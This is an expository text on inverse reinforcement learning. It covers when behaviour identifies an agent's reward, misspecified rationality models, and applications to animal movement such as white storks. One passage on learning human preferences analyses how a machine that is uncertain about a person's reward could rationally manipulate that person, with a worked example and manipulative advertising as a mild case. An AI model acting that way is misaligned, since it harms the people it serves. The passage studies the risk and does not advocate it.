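For a noisy agent, Cao and colleagues describe the feasible set exactly. Let π be a policy that gives every action a positive probability, λ the temperature (κ in the last section) and γ the discount factor. Choose any function v of the state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

makes π the agent's policy and v its soft value, where E is the average over the next state. Every reward that leads to π has this form.

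To prove the first part, try v as the solution of the soft Bellman equation. The state-action value is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)] = λ·ln π(a | s) + v(s)

and the soft value is

λ·ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ·ln Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equation. There is no other solution. If there were two, let d be the largest gap between them in any state. Discounting shrinks the gap to at most γd, and the smooth maximum cannot widen it again, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. The policy is exp((Q − v)/λ), which equals π.

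Conversely, suppose any reward r leads to π, and let V be its soft value. The formula for the policy gives λ·ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s). Solving for r gives the stated form with v = V.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n unknowns are the values of v, one for each state.

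Any two feasible rewards differ by v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)] for some function v, which is shaping with h = −v. If a noisy agent's temperature and discount factor are known, its policy therefore determines its reward up to shaping, which includes adding a constant. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for the econometric model in 2002. The theorem also holds for every γ below 1, so an observer who doesn't know the discount factor cannot learn it from the policy.

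### Two states, one policy, many rewards

Suppose an animal moves between two places, A and B. Each hour it can stay or move, and moves always succeed. Wherever it is, it chooses to be in B next with probability 0.8. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

With v = 0, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. The reward for moving from A is ln 0.8 = −0.22, and the reward for staying there is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If v(B) is 10 instead and v(A) is still 0, the reward for moving from A becomes −0.22 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22, while the reward for staying remains −1.61. The animal accepts the much lower reward for moving because B has a value of 10.

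The last column of the table gives the probability that the animal would move from A if it stopped caring about the future, so that γ became zero:

| Assumption | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Moves from A if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 | 0.05% |
| Reward depends on the place only | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 50% |
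| Staying pays nothing | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | almost 100% |
| Moving pays nothing | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |

All five rewards produce exactly the same behaviour at γ = 0.9, however long we observe it. Under the first, the animal need not plan at all, because its choices would be the same at any discount factor. Every policy has a reward like this, so we can never conclude from a policy alone that an agent looks ahead.

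A single number separates the five rows: c = v(B) − v(A), the amount by which being in B is worth more than being in A. In this example c stays the same when the discount factor changes, and an animal with discount factor γ′ chooses B over A with odds of

4·exp(−(0.9 − γ′)·c)

At γ′ = 0.9 the exponent is zero, so c has no effect on behaviour, but it does at any other discount factor. The remedies below are ways to find c or assume it.

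### A second discount factor or environment

Suppose another animal has the same rewards but ignores the future and leaves A half the time. Its odds are 1, so 4·exp(−0.9c) = 1 and c = 1.54. This gives the third row of the table, up to an added constant.

The two discount factors need to be far apart. With 1,000 recorded choices from each animal, the standard error of c is about 0.1 if the second discount factor is 0, about 1.1 if it is 0.8, and about 11 if it is 0.89. In the last case the observer could not tell whether c is 1.54 or −10. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that two nearly identical settings may identify the reward in theory but magnify every error in practice.

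In a larger state space, a second discount factor lets us identify the reward only if the agent has enough influence over where it goes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for this that a computer can run. The test stacks the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. This means that for every non-constant function of the state, there must be some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value. The two-place animal passes because it can always choose where to be next.

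A change of environment can replace a change of discount factor. Heavy rain might turn the path between A and B to mud, so that moves succeed only half the time. If the rewards for staying and attempting to move do not change, the animal's choices before and after the rain identify those rewards up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give a similar test for two general environments, which requires a larger matrix to have rank 2n − 1. In a simulated grid of 100 cells, they recovered the reward up to a constant from the policies of two agents, one whose moves were random 20 per cent of the time and another whose moves were random 40 per cent of the time. The test is less reliable when the transition probabilities are only estimates, because small errors can raise a matrix's rank, so they also give a safety margin that the matrix must clear.

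Some ambiguities remain however many environments the agent is observed in. One arises when part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it changes independently of the agent's actions. One buffalo may hate rain and another enjoy it, but if neither can affect the rain, adding a reward for it changes no decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. This matters for animal tracking because season, time of day and temperature are all exogenous.

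Assumptions about the form of the reward can help identify it. Rolland and colleagues tested a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons beyond its control. With two environments, the test matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, two environments were enough to identify all three weights exactly. This result depends on the analyst choosing the right three quantities.

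Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. They show that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities can recover the reward, up to constants and scale, in a small, logarithmic number of experiments. For example, if the best place has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, the observer can offer the agent a choice between staying forever in a third place and a gamble that sends it to the best place with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, the third place is worth at most p. Each choice can halve the range of possible rewards, so ten choices fix the reward to within a thousandth. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. An experimenter can do this by rearranging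 a mouse's maze, but someone tracking lions has to wait for the environment to change, for example through a drought or a new fence.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Analysts often assume that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. In the two-place example, moving from A and staying in A must then give the same reward, so ln 0.8 − 0.9·v(B) = ln 0.2 − 0.9·v(A). This again gives c = 1.54, but without data from the second animal.

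The data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the place. If the animal moved from A 80 per cent of the time but stayed in B only 60 per cent of the time, its choices in A would require c = 1.54 and its choices in B c = 0.45, so no such reward would fit. When one does fit, that is some evidence for the assumption, though a reward that also depends on the action fits just as well.

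On the strip, an observer can infer the thorns that Ng and Russell's method missed if the animal's choices are noisy and its reward depends only on the state. At temperature 1, the animal would stay in the middle cell 14 per cent of the time if thorns there were worth −1, and 28 per cent of the time if there were none.

A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant under the same condition on influence that applies to two discount factors. When transitions are deterministic, the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The strip satisfies this because all three cells are one step or less from the middle. The condition fails for an animal on a chessboard that must change cells every hour, because its next cell is always of the opposite colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every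 black cell and subtracting 0.9 from that of every white cell would not affect the animal's choices.

Adversarial IRL uses this remedy to separate the reward g from the shaping function h. According to Kang, the recovery proof by Fu and co-workers requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, linked states that cover the whole space, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If transitions are random, the classifier's score includes h at the state that happened to come next, whereas the agent chose its action using an average over possible next states. Replacing h(s′) with an estimate of that average fixes the mismatch, but the condition on influence must still hold. Cao and colleagues also found that the original theorem was unclear about which actions must be available and was false under some interpretations.

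Kim and co-workers showed in 2021 that observers can also recover a reward from agents that act for a fixed number of steps, provided the reward does not change over time. In the final hour the agent has no future rewards to consider, so it behaves as if γ were zero. Its earlier behaviour shows how it trades rewards now against rewards later. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to agents that receive a known reward at the end. When transitions are certain, and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough. For an animal that starts in the far cell of the strip, that means three hours. The observer needs many such runs instead of one long track, and must know when the agent expects to stop.

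### An action of known reward

Economists usually fix v by stating the reward of one action in every state. Call that action a₀. Kang gives the proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that this is enough. The formula for the policy, applied to a₀, rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − λ·ln π(a₀ | s) + γ·E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

V is the only unknown on the right, and the equation is linear with exactly one solution. Solving for V then gives the reward for every other action.

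If staying has zero reward, the value in A satisfies V = 1.61 + 0.9V, so V(A) = 16.1, and the same calculation gives V(B) = 2.2. The reward for moving from A to B is 13.86, and the reward for moving back is −13.86. So an animal that spends 80 per cent of its time in B has a higher value in A, because there it can still gain the reward for moving to B.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, since it allows any policy with positive probabilities. This is true of behaviour in the original setting, but the choice of which reward to set to zero can change predictions in other settings. In the table, a short-sighted animal is predicted to leave A almost always if the reward for staying is set to zero, but 67 per cent of the time if the reward for moving is set to zero. The choice is harmless only if nobody uses the reward to predict behaviour under a different discount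 factor or different transitions. Fixing a reward is sound when its value is actually known, as with Rust's bus engines.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer may not need the exact reward. Joar Skalse and co-workers group rewards in two ways, by the data they would produce and by the answer they would lead to on the question at hand. The ambiguity is harmless when rewards that would produce the same data always lead to the same answer.

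Skalse and Abate (2024) apply this to three common behaviour models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the two noisy models, maximum causal entropy and the choice rule of Bayesian IRL, perfect data determine the reward except for shaping and how the reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Neither affects the ranking of policies as long as the environment and discount factor stay fixed. All five rewards in the table therefore rank policies the same way at γ = 0.9, so a designer who wants a robot to do the same job in the same environment could use any of them.

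Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less. If the observer sees every best action in every state, all the rewards that fit have the same best policies, but they can rank the other policies differently. On the strip, going to the water is the best policy under both (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, −3, 1). From the middle cell, the animal could instead stay there, or step left and remain in the far cell. Both of these policies are worth 0 under the first reward, but under the second, staying is worth −30 and going left is worth 1.5.

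If the agent shows only some of its best actions, even its set of best policies is uncertain. An animal that always passes a bush on the left may have a reason to, or the right side may be just as good. A constant reward also fits this kind of data because it makes every action equally good, so a robot trained on it could do anything.

### Moving a reward to a new environment

The ambiguity matters most when someone uses the reward to predict behaviour after the environment changes. Suppose an animal that tries to cross a ford succeeds 99 per cent of the time and is swept away the other 1 per cent. The observer can learn at most the average reward for attempting to cross. An average of 1 could come from a reward of 1 in both cases, from 2 for crossing and −98 for being swept away, or from 0 for crossing and 100 for being swept away. If the risk rises to 2 per cent, the averages become 1,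 0 and 2 respectively.

Skalse and Abate prove that no behaviour model with this ambiguity can guarantee the best policy in a new environment if its transition probabilities differ at all from the old one's. On their measure of distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1, the set of rewards that fit the old environment has a spread of 1 in the new one, however small the change. This worst case relies on arbitrarily large rewards, so an analyst who can rule out a reward of 100 for being swept away can also limit the error. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

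Data from several environments can be enough to find a reward that works in a new one, even when they don't identify the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward fitted to two experts works in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information. They tested this in a simulated grid where wind, which the agent cannot influence, pushes it around. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, further experts added no information. A reward that fitted all four produced the right policy under a new distribution. They suspect the number four reflects the number of possible wind directions.

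Estimating a reward in one environment and using it in another also adds statistical error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures. One estimates the reward from the old environment and treats it as known when planning in the new one, so errors in the estimate pass directly into the planning. The other solves both sets of Bellman equations together, which cancels the leading effect of those errors. Experiments on a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. But both procedures need the analyst to fix a normalisation first, and with unlimited data both converge to the answer it implies, which in the two-place example could be 67 per cent or almost 100 per cent.

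### What more data can improve

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly reward estimates improve with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the typical error. They also prove that no method can do much better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct.

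Their measure of error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit, so a combination with no effect doesn't count at all. With only routes A and B from the last section, for example, the estimated costs of walking and open ground could both be too high by the same amount, however large, and the guarantee would still hold.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead use least squares to select one reward from the feasible set, and bound the error in estimating it. They say this selects a representative reward but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Two laboratories that use the method on the same animal should get the same reward, which is useful, but it may not be the animal's own.

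### When the environment is another agent

In a game, each player is part of the other's environment, so watching one fixed pair of strategies is like watching an agent in one environment. Suppose a ranger patrols the north or south of a park with equal probability, and a poacher is equally likely to hunt in either half. The poacher may be indifferent to rangers, or may lose 5 units of utility by meeting one. In the second case, the expected loss is 2.5 in both halves, so the poacher still chooses evenly. If the ranger starts going north 80 per cent of the time, a poacher who is indifferent to rangers keeps choosing evenly. A poacher who dislikes meeting them faces an expected loss of 4 in the north and 1 in the south, and at temperature 1 chooses the south 95 per cent of the time.

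Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this problem can remain however much data is collected. In some games, no method can reliably find a near-optimal strategy for the first player from data collected while that player used any single fixed strategy. Their solution is for the first player to vary its strategy, choosing the variations that reveal most about the other player's reward. After K rounds, the first player's shortfall from its best possible result is then roughly proportional to 1/√K, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. They tested the approach on artificial games and on a simulated wildlife park. It assumes that the poacher responds to each new patrol with its usual noisy best response and does not deliberately mislead the ranger.

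### The same gaps in a potential

Most of these ambiguities have a counterpart when an observer fits a potential φ instead of a reward:

| Ambiguity in a reward | Counterpart in a potential |
|---|---|
| A constant added to every reward | A constant added to φ |
| Reward and temperature multiplied by the same number | φ and σ² multiplied by the same number, if the record has no times |
| A reward for an exogenous variable, such as the weather | A function of time alone added to φ |
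| A discount factor that one policy does not reveal | A friction coefficient that one slowing walk does not reveal |
| States the agent cannot reach | Places no track has crossed |
| A shaping function | None under the first-order law; the arbitrary B(**x**) in Moreno-Bote's reward |

The ambiguity from shaping does not arise under the first-order law because velocity determines the slope of φ wherever the agent goes. If the agent is a planner, φ is its value function, which a policy normally does not determine. This problem did not arise for the planner that chose its own velocity because its reward depended only on position, apart from a known penalty for effort, and it could move in any direction.

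Moreno-Bote's agent also has a known cost and a reward that depends only on its state, in this case its position and velocity. But the agent controls only its acceleration. Over a very short step, its next position depends on its current velocity and not on the acceleration it chooses, so no action can change the expected next value of B(**x**). The condition on influence fails, and B remains undetermined.

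## What follows from a wrong model of the agent's rationality

The remedies in the last section assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Nobody knows this exactly for a person or an animal, and a wrong guess can badly distort the inferred reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well might infer that the student would rather lose sleep than finish on time. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to meet the deadline.

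### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p. The planner, which includes any biases and mistakes, turns the reward into a policy π = p(R). They assume the observer knows π perfectly for every situation the agent could face, so further observation cannot help.

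For any reward at all, some planner produces π. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. On the three-cell strip, where the animal walks right to the water and stays there, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best total | 1 at the waterhole |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst total | −1 at the waterhole |
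| Follows a fixed rule: right, right, stay | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the best immediate reward | 1 for each action the animal actually takes, 0 for the others |

An animal that walks to a waterhole might want water and be good at reaching it, hate water and always choose the worst way to avoid it, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Moving the waterhole would reveal a rule of always walking right, but not a rule that specifies where to walk for every possible location of the water. This ambiguity is therefore harder to resolve than those that remain under a known behaviour model, some of which an observer can resolve by watching the agent in more environments.

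A helper who doesn't know the reward also has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and co-workers to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward exists under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work for inferring an agent's reward function. They measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

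Suppose (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits. A program can compute the policy by applying p to R, which adds only a few instructions. Turning that policy into a fixed rule with zero reward adds a few more, so the fixed-rule pair is almost as short as the simplest pair. The same holds for the planner that maximises immediate reward. Adding two minus signs turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), so an agent and its anti-rational double also have nearly the same complexity.

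Even small differences in program length matter because, in the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The proof limits the difference in length between an agent and its double but doesn't establish which is shorter. A program that searches for the largest number is about as long as one that searches for the smallest, so there is little reason to expect the prior to favor the rational agent. The result also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

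The claim that the planner-reward pair people would consider correct is much more complex than the fixed rule is a conjecture. The support for it is a set of examples showing how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier answers.

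The conjecture is less convincing for simple agents. If "find the shortest way to water" is the most compact description of what an animal does, then the shortest program for its fixed rule would probably contain a search for water too. Choosing the shortest program would then recover the right structure but attribute all of it to the planner. The observer still couldn't tell whether the animal likes water or dislikes it and acts against that preference, so the argument about R and −R holds even if the conjecture is false. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the fixed-rule explanation.

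### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, and that these don't follow from the observations. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

A buffalo that avoided water would die, so natural selection gives us a reason to reject the hypothesis that buffalo hate water and plan perversely. This reasoning helps less with people because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, human goals differ from what evolution selects for.

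People can also say what they want, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why this doesn't settle the question. To check an inferred reward against a person's own report, an experimenter must already know which biases affect the report. The report is also behaviour, so a sufficiently odd planner can explain it too. Speech is still useful if we accept a modest assumption, such as that people are mostly sincere about simple wants. If someone says "I'm thirsty" and then walks to a tap, there is little practical doubt about what they want.

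Another source of information is the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two rewards are opposites in this hand. We might be able to tell them apart by reading Alice's program, which might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it is below half. But we would have to know that a particular variable stands for her chance of winning. We might learn this from the variable's name in a program, but the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

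### Learning human preferences from behaviour

The argument bears directly on a proposal associated with Stuart Russell, who brought the inverse problem into machine learning. Under this proposal, designers would leave a powerful AI system uncertain about what people want and let it learn their preferences from what they do, rather than give it a fixed objective.

The choice among pairs wouldn't matter if the only goal were prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by a co-author of the Occam's razor paper, compares the pairs to two physical theories that agree about every possible observation, so that either can be used for forecasting. But the choice does matter for a machine that acts on people's behalf. If the machine accepts R, it will bring a person water, and if it accepts −R, it will take the water away, although both pairs predicted the person's behaviour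 equally well.

Giving even a small probability to a wrong reward can lead a machine to manipulate a person it is able to influence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could change someone's behaviour to serve a different reward that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose the machine gives a 1 per cent probability to the theory that the person would truly want the new outcome, which would then be worth 100, and 99 per cent to the theory that the change would lower their real welfare from 1 to 0.5. Its expected score from interfering is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1.5, compared with 1 for leaving the person alone, so it interferes. They describe manipulative advertising as a mild present-day version, in which a system pushes people to buy a product and then counts the purchases as proof that they like it.

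The proposal may still work, but its designers have to supply assumptions about human rationality, and a larger record of behaviour can't replace those assumptions.

### Can a machine learn the biases?

Shah and colleagues tried two sets of assumptions that rule out the worst explanations. Both include the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One set adds that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks, and the other adds that the person is close to optimal.

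They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One planned optimally. Two discounted the future in a way that made nearby rewards tempting: the first gave in, and the second foresaw the temptation and took a detour. The others were short-sighted, overconfident about their moves, or underconfident. The remaining six were noisy versions of the same agents. A neural network learned the planner, and the team then scored each inferred reward by how much of the maximum true reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing it. Averaging their detailed results gives:

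| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy planning | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained first on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns planner and reward | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns planner and reward from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

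Learning the planner protected the method against a wrong guess about noise. It helped little with the noise-free biases, where assuming optimal planning worked just as well. The scoring partly explains this, because an agent that finds the best square and stays there earns most of the reward. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. The averages support that for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scores 9 points higher, but not for noisy ones, where it scores more than 40 points lower.

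The network that learned everything from scratch earned the same 2.6 per cent for each of the 12 demonstrators. It had probably put all of the behaviour into the planner, as in the fixed-rule explanation, and left the reward with no information. Yet it was the best at predicting actions, matching an optimal demonstrator's choices on new grids 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the next best method.

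### When a bias helps the observer

Suppose the middle cell of the strip contains either grass worth 0.5 or thorns worth −1. A far-sighted animal crosses it in both cases to reach water worth 1, so an observer can't tell from its walk which is there. An animal that looks only one hour ahead steps into grass but stays in the far cell to avoid thorns, so its short-sightedness lets the observer infer what the middle cell contains.

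This works only if the observer knows that the animal is short-sighted. If he assumes instead that it plans far ahead, he will see it stay in the far cell and conclude that this cell must be worth at least 0.8 an hour, when its true reward is zero. He will make this mistake even if he knows about the thorns and the water.

Chan and colleagues tested both effects in simulation. They changed one part of Bellman's equation at a time to produce biases such as optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and short-sightedness. In random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards, they gave the observer the correct model of the bias and measured the final probability it assigned to the true reward. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. Optimism revealed the most, followed by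 an illusion of control in which agents underestimated how much outcomes differed in likelihood.

The comparison used the most informative setting of each bias, and extreme settings often made the inference worse. It therefore shows that a bias can help inference, but not that people's actual biases do. When the observer instead treated a biased agent as a noisy optimiser, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's guess before seeing any data. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was still better than ignoring the bias.

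### Errors in temperature, discounting and dynamics

Skalse and Abate ask more generally how far an agent can depart from the assumed behaviour model before the inferred reward goes wrong, and they derive exact conditions for the three common behaviour models. As described in the last section, a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour fixes only the ratio of reward to temperature. An analyst who assumes twice the true temperature therefore infers a reward twice as large, apart from shaping, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if the temperature is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If an animal acts consistently by the water but erratically at a ford, an analyst who assumes one temperature will underrate its preferences at the ford.

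An error in the discount factor does more damage. Suppose an animal can walk to grass one hour away or water five hours away, each with a reward of 2, and the episode ends when it arrives. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the grass has a value of 1.8 and the water 1.18, so the animal picks the grass 65 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows the grass's reward but assumes γ = 0.5 infers a reward of 12.2 for the water, because a smaller reward would not explain how often the animal walks that far. With the true discount factor, that reward gives the water a value of 7.2, compared with 1.8 for the grass, which reverses the animal's actual ranking.

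Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.89. The analyst can then add v(s) − 0.89·E[v(s′)] to the reward, for any function v of the state, without changing the fit. This equals v(s) − 0.9·E[v(s′)] plus 0.01·E[v(s′)]. The first part is harmless shaping at the true discount factor, but the second can change which behaviour is optimal. If v is 1,000 in some state, the second part adds 10 to the reward for moving there. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* found that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward. An analyst who has good reason to keep v small can limit the harm.

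Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the water on the near bank of a river is worth 2 to an animal and the water on the far bank 3, but an attempt to cross succeeds only half the time and otherwise brings nothing. The animal favours the near bank, since 2 is more than the average of 1.5 it would get by trying to cross. An analyst who believes that crossing always succeeds will infer that the far water is worth only 1.5, and will wrongly predict that the animal would ignore a new bridge. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and co-workers in which a related error, being wrong about which options the agent had, sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference.

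### Agents with false beliefs

An agent plans with the transition probabilities it believes in, so even a perfect model of the environment may be the wrong one to use when inferring its utility. An elephant might walk 10 kilometres to a waterhole that dried up last week. An analyst who knows that the waterhole is dry, and assumes that the elephant knows too, has to infer that the elephant values something there other than water.

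Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities first and its reward afterwards. They assume that these beliefs stay fixed and that the agent chooses noisily but sensibly given them. The analyst watches the agent on tasks with known rewards and looks for the believed probabilities that make its actions most likely under the soft Bellman equation. These can then be used to infer the reward on a new task.

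Behaviour on a single known task is not enough to infer what an agent believes its actions do. If the agent's goal is the north-east corner, the belief that every action leads straight to that corner explains anything it does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals and required one set of beliefs to explain the behaviour on all of them. They also tried assuming that the agent only confuses one real action with another, such as expecting to go right after pressing left. In simulated grids, both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate. When a simulated agent had badly wrong beliefs, standard maximum-entropy IRL failed to recover its reward, but it succeeded when given the inferred beliefs.

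In one study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, which is plausible because people tend to underestimate inertia. The study was possible because the players' goal, landing between two flags, was known. An analyst watching a wild elephant has no task with a known reward. If the elephant walks to a dry water hole, it may wrongly believe there is water there, or it may like mud, and both explanations predict the same walk. If it never returns, that would favour the false belief.

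### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how agents make mistakes. The analyst scales the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, then states only a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k's total reward falls short of the best possible. The analyst keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits.

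Suppose an animal divides its time equally between feeding patches A and B, and its average reward is at most 0.1 below the best available. Then the rewards of A and B can't differ by more than 0.2, and the reward of a third patch C can't exceed their average by more than 0.1. A second animal that divides its time between A and C adds its own limits. Neither animal has to behave optimally for these limits to hold, and adding more animals can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it.

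Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards that remain. The first depends on how close some mixture of the demonstrators is to optimal behaviour. The second requires the demonstrators to differ enough that each seriously wrong reward breaks at least one of the limits, but none of them has to be near-optimal. They also construct cases in which the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error.

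Both guarantees require the stated limits to be true. If the analyst states a limit of 0.1 but the animal falls short by 0.3, the method may discard the true reward. To state a limit, the analyst must already know something about how well the animal performs under a reward that nobody has yet identified. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, expressed as one number per demonstrator. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so the analyst needs another rule to choose among the remaining rewards.

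### Telling different goals from different randomness

Animals in a group may differ in their goals, or only in how consistently they pursue them. If an analyst assumes one temperature for all of them, a wandering animal may appear to have a different goal from a steady one. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) attempts to separate these two differences using unlabeled tracks.

Their model has K reward classes and H temperatures. Each track comes from one combination of reward class and temperature, and all reward classes share the same set of temperatures. The fitting procedure starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each track belongs to each combination, and uses these probabilities to update the rewards, the temperatures and the share of tracks in each combination. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. They choose K and H by minimising the Bayesian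 information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a better fit and higher for more parameters.

Two conventions make the inferred reward and temperature unique. The first requires rewards to average zero over the actions in each state, which selects one reward from all those that differ by shaping. The second requires every reward to have the same overall size. Each policy then corresponds to a vector, the reward divided by the temperature. The vector's direction identifies the reward class, and its length identifies the temperature.

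The theorem says that the distribution of trajectories determines K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the shares, up to the order of the labels. It requires the following:

- The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the features that make up the reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- All K × H combinations occur, and no two rewards or temperatures are equal.
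- The trajectories are long enough, for which 2KH|S| − 1 steps are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states.

Under the same conditions, a model with one temperature and KH reward classes can't reproduce the data, since all its arrows would have the same length. That result depends on the convention that every class's reward has the same size. Without that convention, KH classes with one temperature would fit exactly as well. Halving the strength of a stork's preferences has the same effect on its flight as doubling the randomness of its choices, so a higher temperature in the model could equally reflect weaker preferences.

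### Four kinds of stork

Zhu and colleagues applied the model to white storks tagged as nestlings in south-west Germany. They took each bird's location at about noon every day from August to October and counted each autumn as a separate track, which gave 140 tracks from 79 birds and 10,343 daily steps. The map had 7,893 cells, each 20 kilometres wide. In the model, a stork could stay in its cell or head in one of eight directions, and the distance it then covered was random, with the same probabilities for all birds. The reward depended on where the bird could expect to be the next day and on whether it stayed put.

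BIC selected four reward classes and three temperatures: 0.544, 0.801 and 1.048. Assigning each track to its most probable combination gives:

| Reward class | Low temperature | Medium | High | Mean age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. South-west by a direct route | 17 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2. South-west with more stops | 0 | 5 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 3. Stays in the north | 7 | 44 | 15 | 2.40 |
| 4. Far to the south | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.02 |

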